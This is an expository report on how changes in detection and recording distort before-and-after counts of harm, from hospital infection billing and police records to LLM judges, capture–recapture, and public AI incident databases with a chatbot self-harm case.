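Kawai and colleagues (2015) studied bills from 569 hospitals in California, Massachusetts and New York in *Impact of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services Hospital-Acquired Conditions Policy on Billing Rates*. They used an interrupted time series, which in simplified form is:

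log odds of a billed infection = a + b × time + c × policy + d × time since policy

b is the trend before the policy, c is the immediate change when it starts and d is the change in trend afterwards. The odds of a bill listing a blood-vessel catheter infection had been rising by 17% a quarter. They dropped by 25% when the policy began and then declined slowly. For urinary catheter infections, the odds had been rising by 19% a quarter, dropped by 13% and then levelled off.

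Lee and colleagues (2012) had already studied the same policy using clinical data, in *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals*. At 398 hospitals, infection-control staff identified cases from laboratory results and symptoms, using national definitions unrelated to payment. The table gives the immediate change in odds for the bills and the change relative to the existing trend for the clinical data.

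| | Bills (Kawai and colleagues) | Clinical surveillance (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Trend before the policy | Rising | Falling |
| Bloodstream infections from catheters | Down 25% | No change (ratio 1.00) |
| Urinary infections from catheters | Down 13% | No significant change (ratio 1.03) |
| What the policy seems to have done | Reduced infections at once | Had no measurable effect |

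The clinical data are more convincing. Before the policy, billed infections were rising steeply while the infections that clinical staff identified were falling, so the bills were already a poor guide to the trend. Lee and colleagues also looked at pneumonia in patients on ventilators, which was not on Medicare's list. Its rate followed the same course as the others, with a ratio of 0.99. The two studies covered different sets of hospitals, and the clinical figures aren't completely independent because surveillance staff work for the hospitals they monitor. But the result was the same in states that did not require hospitals to report infections. Kawai and colleagues cautioned that the drop in billing might reflect changes in coding.

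*Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs* (Bastani, Goh and Bayati, 2019) tests for one such change: whether hospitals were marking infections acquired during a stay as present on admission. It compares states with strict and lax rules on reporting harm, since false coding is riskier where regulators are stricter. It estimates that hospitals miscoded more than 10,000 infections a year, which cost Medicare about $200 million. The estimate assumes that the states did not differ in other ways that affect infections or coding, which is hard to verify. If it is roughly right, part of the apparent success came from hospitals moving infections from one category to another, much as Washington's police had moved thefts into the under-$50 category.

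### When reviewers and records change

Record review depends on judgment, and reviewers often disagree about whether care caused harm. Researchers measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When harm is rare, reviewers can agree on nearly every record and still score 0. If two reviewers each flag 3% of records at random, they will agree on 94% of all records (0.97² + 0.03²), almost always because neither flagged the record.

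In the second phase of the Safer Patients Initiative, the main reviewer found 22 harmful events in 725 records, but agreement on which patients were affected was no better than chance (a kappa of 0). In the first phase, two pharmacists who checked prescriptions against set criteria reached a kappa of about 0.7. Benning also reports that two reviewers assessed whether the same 91 deaths were preventable. One found none that was more likely than not preventable, while the other found five. If the first had read only the older records and the second only the newer ones, preventable deaths would have appeared to rise from zero. If both had read records from each period, their disagreement would have made the result less precise without creating a false trend.

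Reviewers' judgments can also shift together as medical opinion changes. Doctors long regarded some bloodstream infections from catheters as an unavoidable risk of intensive care. In 2006 Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported that a set of simple precautions had cut them by 66%. A reviewer who had read that study would have good reason to call an infection preventable, while an earlier reviewer would not. The recorded amount of preventable harm could then rise because doctors had learned how to prevent more of these infections.

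Records may become more complete, which raises the capture probability just as better monitoring does. *Insights into temporal patterns of hospital patient safety* lists changes in recording among the reasons long-term trends are hard to interpret. A safety programme that teaches staff to document care better will cause the same problem, and comparing against control hospitals won't remove it if only the participating hospitals receive the training.

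Much can depend on these judgments, as the Netherlands shows. A national programme that began in 2008 aimed to halve preventable harm in hospitals by the end of 2012, according to *The association between quality system development stage and the implementation*. Dutch researchers reviewed almost 16,000 admissions from 2004, 2008 and 2011–12. Preventable harm fell by 45% between 2008 and 2011–12, close to the target. When the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and between hospitals, the fall was 30% and could have been due to chance (p = 0.10). The overall rate of harm hardly changed.

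Together, those two trends imply that unavoidable harm rose. Suppose that in 2008 care harmed 80 of every 1,000 patients, and that reviewers judged 30 of those cases preventable and 50 unavoidable. If preventable cases fell by 45% to about 17 while the total stayed at 80, unavoidable cases must have risen to about 63. Hospitals may have prevented many injuries while sicker patients suffered more unavoidable ones, or reviewers may have become less willing to call an injury preventable. A broader idea of preventability would have raised the preventable count, so it can't explain the fall. Shojania and Marang-van de Mheen (2015) discussed the Dutch results in an editorial, *Temporal trends in patient safety in the Netherlands*, and asked in its subtitle whether the results mark "the end of adverse events as a useful metric".

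Researchers can test for drift by having today's reviewers reread old records:

corrected ratio = new records, today's reviewers ÷ old records, today's reviewers

Suppose the original reviewers found harm in 4% of the old records, and today's reviewers find it in 5% of the same records and 6% of new ones. The published figures would show a 50% rise (from 4% to 6%), but with the same reviewers for both periods the rise is 20% (from 5% to 6%). The rest comes from stricter reviewing, which raised the rate for the old records by 25% (from 4% to 5%).

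Better still, researchers can mix records from all periods before anyone reads them, as Landrigan and colleagues did, and hide the dates. Reviewers who know which records are old may judge them by the standards of the time. Even with the dates hidden, a drug or a form can reveal the period, so researchers should ask reviewers to guess it, as Benning did. They can then check whether the result holds among the records whose period the reviewer couldn't identify.

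None of this corrects for records becoming more detailed, because every reviewer sees the added detail. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing only events that staff have always documented, such as a second operation or a dangerously abnormal blood test. Even then, the count of abnormal results may rise because doctors order the test more often. The restriction also leaves out harms that appear only in free-text notes, so the narrower measure may follow a different trend from harm as a whole.

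Software can do part of the reviewers' work. *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records* (2018) reviews programs that search electronic records for triggers. A hospital can run the same version over ten years of records, and an AI developer could do the same with stored transcripts. Fatigue and changing opinions then don't affect the search, although people must still check the results if the program can't tell an injury from an illness. If the hospital updates the program, it has to run the new version over the old records too.

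Automated searches also find different events from the ones staff report. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality describes a seven-month comparison by Ferranti and colleagues at a large American medical centre, in which software detected 710 injuries from drugs and staff reported 205, but only 40 appeared in both sets. Most of the injuries the software found involved low blood sugar, which shows up in laboratory results. A hospital that switched from reports to software would therefore change the kinds of harm it counted as well as the number, and a policy aimed at low blood sugar would seem more important.

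## What can be calculated when the chance of detection is uncertain?

Evaluators rarely know exactly what share of incidents a log captures, but they often have partial evidence. An old audit may show that the share was at least 70%, people may have checked some of a detector's decisions, or there may be a second incomplete log. Statisticians have methods for using each kind of evidence. Some of these methods give a range instead of a single figure, and the range can be too wide to show whether a policy worked.

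### Bounds

If exposure stays constant, the correction that researchers can make after auditing police records applies to any incident log:

true ratio = recorded ratio × (old capture ÷ new capture)

An evaluator who knows only limits on the capture probabilities before and after a policy change can still set limits on how much the actual number of incidents changed. Suppose recorded incidents rose 1.6-fold and the developer had captured at least 70% of incidents before its new policy. Capture can't exceed 100%, so actual incidents rose by a factor of at least 1.6 × 0.7 ÷ 1 = 1.12, an increase of at least 12%, however good the new monitoring is. The same reasoning can confirm an improvement. If recorded incidents fell to 0.6 of their old number and the developer now captures at least 80%, actual incidents fell to at most 0.6 × 1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75 of their old number, a fall of at least 25%.

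Bounds are most useful for incidents that the old system already captured well. If the old system captured between 25% and 40% of incidents and the new one captures between 60% and 90%, a 1.6-fold rise in recorded incidents could mean anything from a 56% fall in actual incidents to a 7% rise. Staff reported only 1.3% of the serious prescribing errors in Sydney, so the same rise there would be consistent with a fall of up to 98%.

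Researchers can also calculate how large a recording error would have to be to explain away a finding, so that readers can judge whether an error that large is plausible. *Heightened risk of fatal police violence in and around reservations* found that American Indian and Alaska Native people were more likely to be killed by police in and near reservations than far from them. The difference could be false if records more often list these victims under another race when they die far from reservations. This error would explain the whole difference if the true number of distant deaths were 2.53 to 4.58 times the recorded number, meaning that the records misclassified between 60% and 78% of those victims.

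Evaluators need evidence for the limits they set on the chance of detection. *Surveying Residential Burglaries* (2012) argues that there is no basis for treating the errors in police counts as random, so evaluators can't assume that this chance stayed close to its old level.

False alarms can also make the bounds wrong, because the formula assumes that every entry is a real incident. If 10% of the entries after the policy are false alarms, and none were before, real incidents in the log rose only 1.44-fold. The lower bound in the first example then drops from 1.12 to 1.01, so the proven increase shrinks from 12% to about 1%.

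### Missed cases and false alarms

Rogan and Gladen dealt with false alarms in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which warned that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Their correction uses two properties of a test or detector. Sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases it correctly leaves unflagged. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are real. The flagged cases are a mixture of real ones and false alarms:

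flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a developer scans a million conversations before a policy and a million afterwards, and has improved its detector in between.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 1,000 | 800 |
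| Sensitivity | 50% | 90% |
| Harmful conversations flagged | 500 | 720 |
| Harmless conversations flagged (specificity 99.9%) | 999 | 999 |
| All flags | 1,499 | 1,719 |

The flagged share rises from 0.15% to 0.172%, although prevalence falls from 0.10% to 0.08%. With the right sensitivity and specificity, the correction recovers both prevalences. But small errors in the assumed specificity change the estimates greatly, because most of the flags are false alarms. The next table applies the correction to the same flags and sensitivities, changing only the specificity the developer assumes.

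| Assumed specificity | Prevalence before | Prevalence after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | 0.200% | 0.136% | down 32% |
| 99.90% | 0.100% | 0.080% | down 20% |
| 99.88% | 0.060% | 0.058% | down 4% |
| 99.87% | 0.040% | 0.047% | up 17% |
| 99.85% | 0 | 0.024% | up from nothing |

If specificity is 99.87% instead of 99.88%, the calculated result changes from a slight improvement to a deterioration. At 99.85%, false alarms alone would account for every flag in the first period.

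*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, gives a real example with HIV tests in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In an earlier validation study against a more accurate test, the rapid test had detected 208 of 221 infections (94.1% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected women (96.9% specificity). Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%.

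That result depends heavily on one woman. Without her false positive, specificity would have been 100% and the corrected prevalence 5.7%. With one more false positive, the corrected prevalence would have been about −1%. A negative result means that the sensitivity and specificity are incompatible with the share of positive tests, either by chance or because the test performs differently in the new population. Edwards and colleagues put the standard error at 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself, and about four-fifths of the variance comes from the uncertainty about specificity:

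variance from specificity = specificity × (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)² ÷ [r × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²]

Here r is the number of harmless cases in the validation study. In the chatbot example, people would have to check about 1.5 million harmless conversations, more than the developer scanned, to keep this source of error within 10% of the first period's prevalence.

There is a cheaper way to deal with the false alarms. People can check a random sample of the flags and calculate:

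true incidents = flags × share of flags confirmed ÷ sensitivity

Reviewers would confirm about a third of the flags in the first period. A sample of 400 flags would be enough to measure that share to within about 14% of its value, without an estimate of specificity. Reviewers would have to repeat the check after the policy because the share rises to 42%. If the developer reused the old share, it would estimate about 640 incidents in the second period instead of 800, and its estimate of the improvement would be nearly twice the true size.

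Sensitivity remains difficult to measure because it depends on the incidents that the detector missed. In the first period, only one in 2,000 unflagged conversations is harmful, so reviewers sampling at random would have to read about 200,000 of them to find 100 harmful ones.

### Language models as judges

AI developers increasingly use language models to judge whether a response is correct or harmful. These LLM judges have a sensitivity and specificity, like any other test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, with an estimated sensitivity of 87.1% and specificity of 96.8%. With those error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction lowers a raw share of 5% to 2.1% but leaves a raw share of 20% at 20%, because false alarms and missed cases balance at that level. The correction therefore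 mattered most for pairs of reviewers who seldom agreed.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people see answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs. Lee and colleagues used a random 10% of the human choices to estimate the judge's error rates, corrected its verdicts on the other 90%, and repeated this 100 times. For each of six models, the corrected win rates averaged close to the true rate. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide for a developer to confirm a change of a few points.

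Since the method needs human labels anyway, the developer could instead estimate the rate from those labels alone. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues examined was accurate enough to improve on this, although GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Their analysis also shows why rare incidents are so difficult. If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity, q, and can evaluate an unlimited number of cases, it gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone only when:

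q × (1 − q) ÷ (2q − 1)² < prevalence × (1 − prevalence)

q must exceed about 85% when half of all cases are positive, and about 99.9% when one in 1,000 is. These thresholds assume that people label a random sample. A sample containing extra positive cases can make the judge's estimate more precise.

The Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid if harmful cases become rarer, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when those rates change. The correction divides by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless cases equally often. Dividing by J magnifies errors in the flagged share. An error of one percentage point becomes 1.1 points if J is 0.9, but 10 points if J is 0.1.

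Fiedler compared two models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's, so the judge was much better at telling right from wrong in Qwen's answers. When Fiedler used a single set of error rates for both models, one comparison in the case study put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting the scores with shared error rates made the comparison worse than not correcting them.

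The same danger arises when evaluating a safety policy, which means comparing two periods instead of two models. If the policy leads the model to phrase its harmful answers more subtly, the judge's sensitivity may fall. A developer that measured the judge's error rates only before the policy would then mistake a drop in detected harmful answers for a drop in harmful answers. To avoid this, the developer needs human labels from both periods.

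### Two incomplete lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Capture–recapture applies this reasoning to any two incomplete lists of the same events. Suppose a developer's automated monitor finds 120 incidents and users report 60, with 24 incidents on both lists. The monitor found 24 of the 60 that users reported, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all incidents, there were 120 ÷ 0.4 = 300:

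total = first list × second list ÷ overlap = 120 × 60 ÷ 24 = 300

Together the lists contain 156 different incidents, so 144 are missing from both. This can also be calculated directly from the 96 incidents that only the monitor found and the 36 that only users reported:

missing from both = (only on first list × only on second list) ÷ on both lists = 96 × 36 ÷ 24 = 144

*Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* used this formula to estimate how many deaths were missing from both official and church records.

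The formula requires the lists to be independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. Real lists often aren't independent. In Ontario, a laboratory that confirms a case of whooping cough often triggers the official report, according to *Under-reporting of pertussis in Ontario*. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes a similar link in Norway, where a doctor may learn from the authorities that a death was work-related and then record that on the death certificate. Such positive dependence makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Negative dependence makes the estimated total too large, and could arise if users don't bother to report incidents that the monitor has visibly stopped.

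The formula can give too low a total when some incidents are easier to find than others, even if neither list influences the other. The earlier example had 1,000 conspicuous incidents and 1,000 subtle ones. If each of two channels independently finds half of the conspicuous incidents and a tenth of the subtle ones, each finds 600, with 260 in common. The formula then gives about 1,385 incidents instead of 2,000. Applied separately to the two kinds, it gives 1,000 for each, which is correct. This works only if people can sort the incidents into groups within which all incidents are equally easy to find.

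An odds ratio measures the strength of the dependence. It is 1 if the lists are independent, above 1 if the dependence is positive and below 1 if it is negative. The number missing from both lists is the earlier result multiplied by this ratio:

| Odds ratio | Missing from both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72 | 228 |
| 1 | 144 | 300 |
| 2 | 288 | 444 |
| 4 | 576 | 732 |

Two lists alone can't show which row is right. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) describes a method in which researchers state a plausible range for the odds ratio and calculate a range of totals from it. An analyst who is confident that the odds ratio is between 1 and 2 would report 300 to 444 incidents, before allowing for chance.

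*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) varied the odds ratio in this way for two lists of killings in the Kosovo war, compiled by Human Rights Watch and the American Bar Association. Even with stronger positive dependence, the estimates stayed within an order of magnitude of the one that assumed independence. An estimate that rough helps in judging the scale of a war, but evaluating a safety policy usually requires detecting differences much smaller than tenfold.

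If the dependence stayed the same, the errors before and after a policy would partly cancel out. But a new policy can easily change it. Suppose the developer starts asking users to file a report whenever the monitor interrupts their session. There are still 300 incidents, the monitor still finds 120 and users still report 60, but the number caught by both grows from 24 to 48. The estimated total drops from 300 to 120 × 60 ÷ 48 = 150, so the policy wrongly appears to have halved the number of incidents.

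Errors in matching the lists also affect the estimate. If staff fail to match four incidents that appear on both lists, the overlap falls from 24 to 20 and the estimate rises to 360.

A third list helps analysts check whether two others depend on each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three lists, but only one of the studies it reviewed had done so. Even with three lists, analysts must assume that no further dependence arises among all three together, which the data can't test.

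The most reliable solution is to make one of the lists a random sample. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) calls this an anchor stream (unrelated to the anchor outcomes used in crime research). It gives the example of a community with voluntary testing for a disease. People who think they are at high risk are more likely to volunteer, so their results don't represent everyone. Researchers also test a random sample of residents, which they choose after voluntary testing closes for the day so that being chosen can't affect anyone's decision to volunteer. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) points out that when one list is a random sample, the other doesn't have to be representative at all.

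Suppose the developer's monitor finds 120 incidents in 100,000 sessions. Auditors then check a random 10,000 of those sessions and find 30 incidents, 12 of which the monitor had already caught. The auditors checked a tenth of the sessions, so the other 18 suggest that the monitor missed about 180 incidents overall, for a total of about 300. The audit alone would give the same total, with a margin of error of about 100 incidents. Adding the monitor's list reduces the margin to about 80, because only the number of missed incidents has to be estimated. The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every incident they see. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) extends the method to diagnoses that contain errors, provided the error rates are known.

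### Modelling violations and detection together

Safety inspectors usually leave only one list, the violations they found. A clean report may mean that a site followed the rules or that the inspector missed something. The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a way to model both possibilities, which he named in the title of a 1990 paper, *Detection Controlled Estimation*. In its simplest form:

chance of a recorded violation = V × D

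V is the chance that a violation occurs, which depends on features of the site, and D is the chance that an inspector detects it, which depends on features of the inspection. An inspection finds a violation with probability V × D and finds none with probability 1 − V × D. The analyst estimates V and D by finding the values that make the whole set of inspection results most likely.

In an invented example, two inspectors, A and B, visit similar sites at random, but A is more thorough. After a new safety policy takes effect, A carries out most of the inspections.

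| | A's share of inspections | Violations found by A | Violations found by B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25% | 30% of inspections | 15% of inspections | 18.75% |
| After | 75% | 24% of inspections | 12% of inspections | 21% |

The overall rate of recorded violations rises by 12%, but only because inspector A now does a larger share of the inspections. Each inspector's own rate falls by 20%, so if neither has become less thorough, true violations have fallen by 20%.

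Feinstein applied the approach to more than 1,000 Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspections in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989). His models allowed for missed violations and for violations that persisted from one inspection to the next. He used them to study how detection rates varied among inspectors, which plants were most prone to violations, and whether undetected violations were related to abnormal occurrences at the plants.

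To separate violations (V) from detection (D), an analyst needs variables that affect only one of them. An inspector's identity can affect detection without affecting violations, as long as the site doesn't know who is coming. The age of a site's equipment might affect violations without making them easier to find. If managers sent inspector A to the most dangerous sites, A's higher figures could be due to the sites rather than A's thoroughness, and the method would fail.

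The level of violations is harder to estimate than the change. If A finds violations in 30% of inspections, the true rate could be 30%, if A detects every violation, or 60%, if A detects only half. Random assignment shows that A detects twice as many as B, but not what share of violations A detects. A model can still produce an estimate, but the estimate depends on assumptions about the mathematical shape of V and D or on outside evidence, such as an audit of A's work. The relative detection rates may be enough for a before-and-after comparison, as they are in the example.

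*Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear*, a study of French nuclear power stations, points out that the amount of monitoring may itself depend on how safe a site appears. Bizet (2017) therefore used changes in monitoring that safety had not caused, as Levitt did with election years. In slides on this research, he reports that local monitoring improved compliance with reporting rules but did not affect the care that stations took over safety.

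### Testing a range of errors

When the data can't settle how much recording changed, analysts can repeat a calculation under many assumptions and see when the conclusion fails. Pina-Sánchez, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the impact of measurement error in police recorded crime rates*, did this for criminal damage in 982 London neighbourhoods. They wanted to know whether there was less of it where neighbours trusted one another and were willing to step in to prevent crime, a quality that criminologists call collective efficacy. Their procedure has four steps:

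1. Estimate the relationship using police records as they are.
2. Choose plausible values for the share of crimes recorded, and for how that share varies with collective efficacy.
3. Divide the recorded crime rates by the shares these values imply.
4. Estimate the relationship again for each combination of values.

In police records, a neighbourhood one standard deviation above the average in collective efficacy had 0.26 fewer offences per 1,000 residents, where the average was 2.71 offences. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues considered recording rates of 25%, 35% and 45%, and let the rate rise or fall by up to 10% with each standard deviation of collective efficacy. If police recorded 25% of offences everywhere, the true difference would be about four times the recorded difference.

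The average number of offences would also be four times as large, so the relative difference would remain just under 10%. If police record a constant share of offences, the undercount changes the number of offences but not the percentage difference. For this reason, Pina-Sánchez, Buil-Gil and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Measurement Error in Regression Models*, recommend analysing the logarithm of crime rates when crime is the outcome. They compared police figures with a victim survey for 42 police forces in England and Wales and found that errors tended to grow in proportion to crime. Police recorded an average of 34.7% of the property crimes they examined.

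Even homicide records have gaps. In the same paper, American police figures for 2019 contained on average 89.3% of the homicides in official death statistics, and the share varied considerably between states. Differences in definitions and in where deaths are recorded explain some of this gap, but the gap is still a reason to check an anchor outcome before relying on it.

Logarithms don't help if recording varies with the factor under study. By a rough calculation from the London figures, if recording is 10% higher where collective efficacy is one standard deviation higher, the true difference in criminal damage is about 18% instead of 10%. If recording is 10% lower in those areas, there is no true difference. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues consider the first case more likely, because people who trust their neighbours and the police are more willing to report crimes. Other research supports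 this argument, but the finding still depends on it.

A range of 10% either way, the default in their software, may be far too narrow for a before-and-after study. By their estimates, the share of criminal damage that was recorded in England and Wales rose from roughly 25% in 2011/12 to 45% in 2018/19. That rise alone would have increased recorded offences by 80%, so an evaluation of a policy introduced between those years would have to test changes in recording at least that large.

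## What do public AI incident databases measure?

People outside an AI company can rarely see its incident log, so they usually count incidents using public databases, which volunteers and software compile mainly from news stories. Researchers mostly use the AI Incident Database, the OECD's automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). Nobody knows what share of all incidents any of them captures.

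### How the databases collect cases

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether to accept it and whether it belongs to an incident already on file. By about May 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of 40 each. Most of these contributors seem to submit stories they happen to read, so the yearly total depends partly on the reading habits of a small group.

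The OECD monitor takes clusters of articles from a news service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. An incident must have led to harm, while a hazard could plausibly lead to harm. For example, the monitor classed a case of AI replacing workers as an incident because people had lost their jobs, and an article about the possible use of AI for espionage as a hazard.

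The AI Incident Database applies a different recording rule. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the database's editors also count near harms, such as self-driving Uber cars running red lights, as incidents. They note that AIAAIC indexes similar public reports by its own methods.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
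|---|---|---|
| Who classifies reports | Human editors | Language models |
| Near misses | Count as incidents | Count as hazards, if at all |
| Recent volume | 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 | 326 incidents a month on average in the six months to January 2026 |
| Size of collection | Entry numbers up to 1,618 by July 2026 | About 19,565 incidents and hazards by December 2026 |

The figures for recent volume come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At 326 a month, the OECD monitor would record about 3,900 incidents a year, nearly eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of harm to children by Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), shows a similar gap. Of its 1,331 incidents, 1,143 came from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The researchers removed duplicates, so each incident counts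 towards only one database's figure. They caution that their totals count publicly recorded incidents and don't measure how often AI harms children.

Stanford HAI notes that the AI Incident Database continues to add incidents to earlier years. Recent years are usually less complete than older ones, so the final increase from 2024 to 2025 may be larger than 55%.

The number of entries added in a given period partly reflects how fast the editors work, because they add entries after the events themselves, sometimes long after. Editors added 101 entries to the database from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

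### What counts as one incident?

An entry in the AI Incident Database can cover one event or many. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud. Editors could have recorded a separate incident for each family, but they recorded the whole scandal as one. Another entry covers an official investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot.

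The OECD monitor often overcounts incidents. Its software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a story that returns to the news a month later, for example because a family sues, can be counted as a new incident. It also records general articles about a type of harm as if they described particular events.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* shows how much the choice of unit matters. It reports a search of both databases for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The last column below is calculated from the paper's counts.

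| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD entries that match | 8 | 77 | 9.6-fold |
| OECD individual cases, without duplicates or general articles | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |
| AI Incident Database entries that match | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| AI Incident Database individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| Harms described in AI Incident Database entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | At least 5,000-fold |

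Two entries account for almost all of the growth in the last row. One concerns chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm, and the other an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking. OpenAI published such figures while announcing improvements to ChatGPT's safety, so a disclosure that accompanied a safety measure helped multiply the recorded harm. The statement also counted users in distress, not harmful answers, so it doesn't show how many such incidents took place.

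### From a conversation to a database

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is thinking of suicide, and it fails to discourage him. For the conversation to become an entry in a database, it has to pass the framework's six filters:

1. **Detection.** Someone must notice the harm. The man may not see anything wrong with the answer, and usually nobody else reads it.
2. **Attribution.** If he later hurts himself, his family or doctor must connect this with the chatbot. They may not know that he used one.
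3. **Recording.** The conversation must survive. He may have deleted it, or the company may keep it only briefly.
4. **Disclosure.** Someone with access to the record must report it, perhaps by going to a journalist or filing a lawsuit. Grief, shame or a confidential settlement can prevent this.
5. **Capture.** A volunteer must see the story and submit it, or the OECD's news service must pick it up.
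6. **Scope.** The editors or the language model must decide that it meets the database's definition.

A safety policy can affect nearly all of these steps, for instance by having the developer keep conversations longer. Publicity can change the count even if the developer does nothing. After a widely reported lawsuit, other families may check a relative's chat history for the first time, and reporters may look for similar cases.

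Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). He described the world's news coverage as "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI.

The OECD says on its website that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share adjusts for the total amount of AI news but doesn't show whether AI is becoming safer. If the number of AI stories doubles because of product launches and company results while incidents grow by half, the share falls by a quarter, regardless of any change in the risk of using AI.

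### Separate trends for harm and exposure

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* tries to estimate the trend in harm despite these gaps. An analyst begins with a question in a fixed form, which the paper calls SORT:

- **Subject:** who or what is at risk
- **Opportunity:** what exposes them to the harm
- **Risk event:** the harm to count
- **Timeframe:** the period for each count

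The self-harm question covers conversations between American users and chatbots (subject) in which the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm (opportunity). The analyst counts how many of these conversations in a calendar year (timeframe) involve the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them (risk event). Fixing the question in advance prevents the analyst from counting deaths one year and harmful answers the next.

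The analyst then makes separate estimates of total harm and total exposure in two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement, such as an official register. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources or, failing that, asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, the method requires the analyst to give no estimate. Incident databases serve mainly to set a minimum for harm. Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate, and the two trends together place the question in one of four categories:

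| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per unit of exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per unit of exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is too uncertain, the question is unclassifiable. To judge this, the analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the true value probably lies between half and twice the estimate. A computer then draws thousands of values from these ranges and counts how often each category results. The paper gives no formal way to choose the factors, so the probabilities depend on the analyst's judgment.

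### The self-harm case

No public source counts the relevant conversations, so the researchers built an estimate from ChatGPT's user numbers:

relevant conversations per week = American users of all chatbots × 0.15%

They estimated that the number of Americans using chatbots each week grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. The 0.15% comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and is the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. To estimate harm, the researchers multiplied the number of relevant conversations by the share of responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards. They put this share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as OpenAI replaced one default model with another.

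| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

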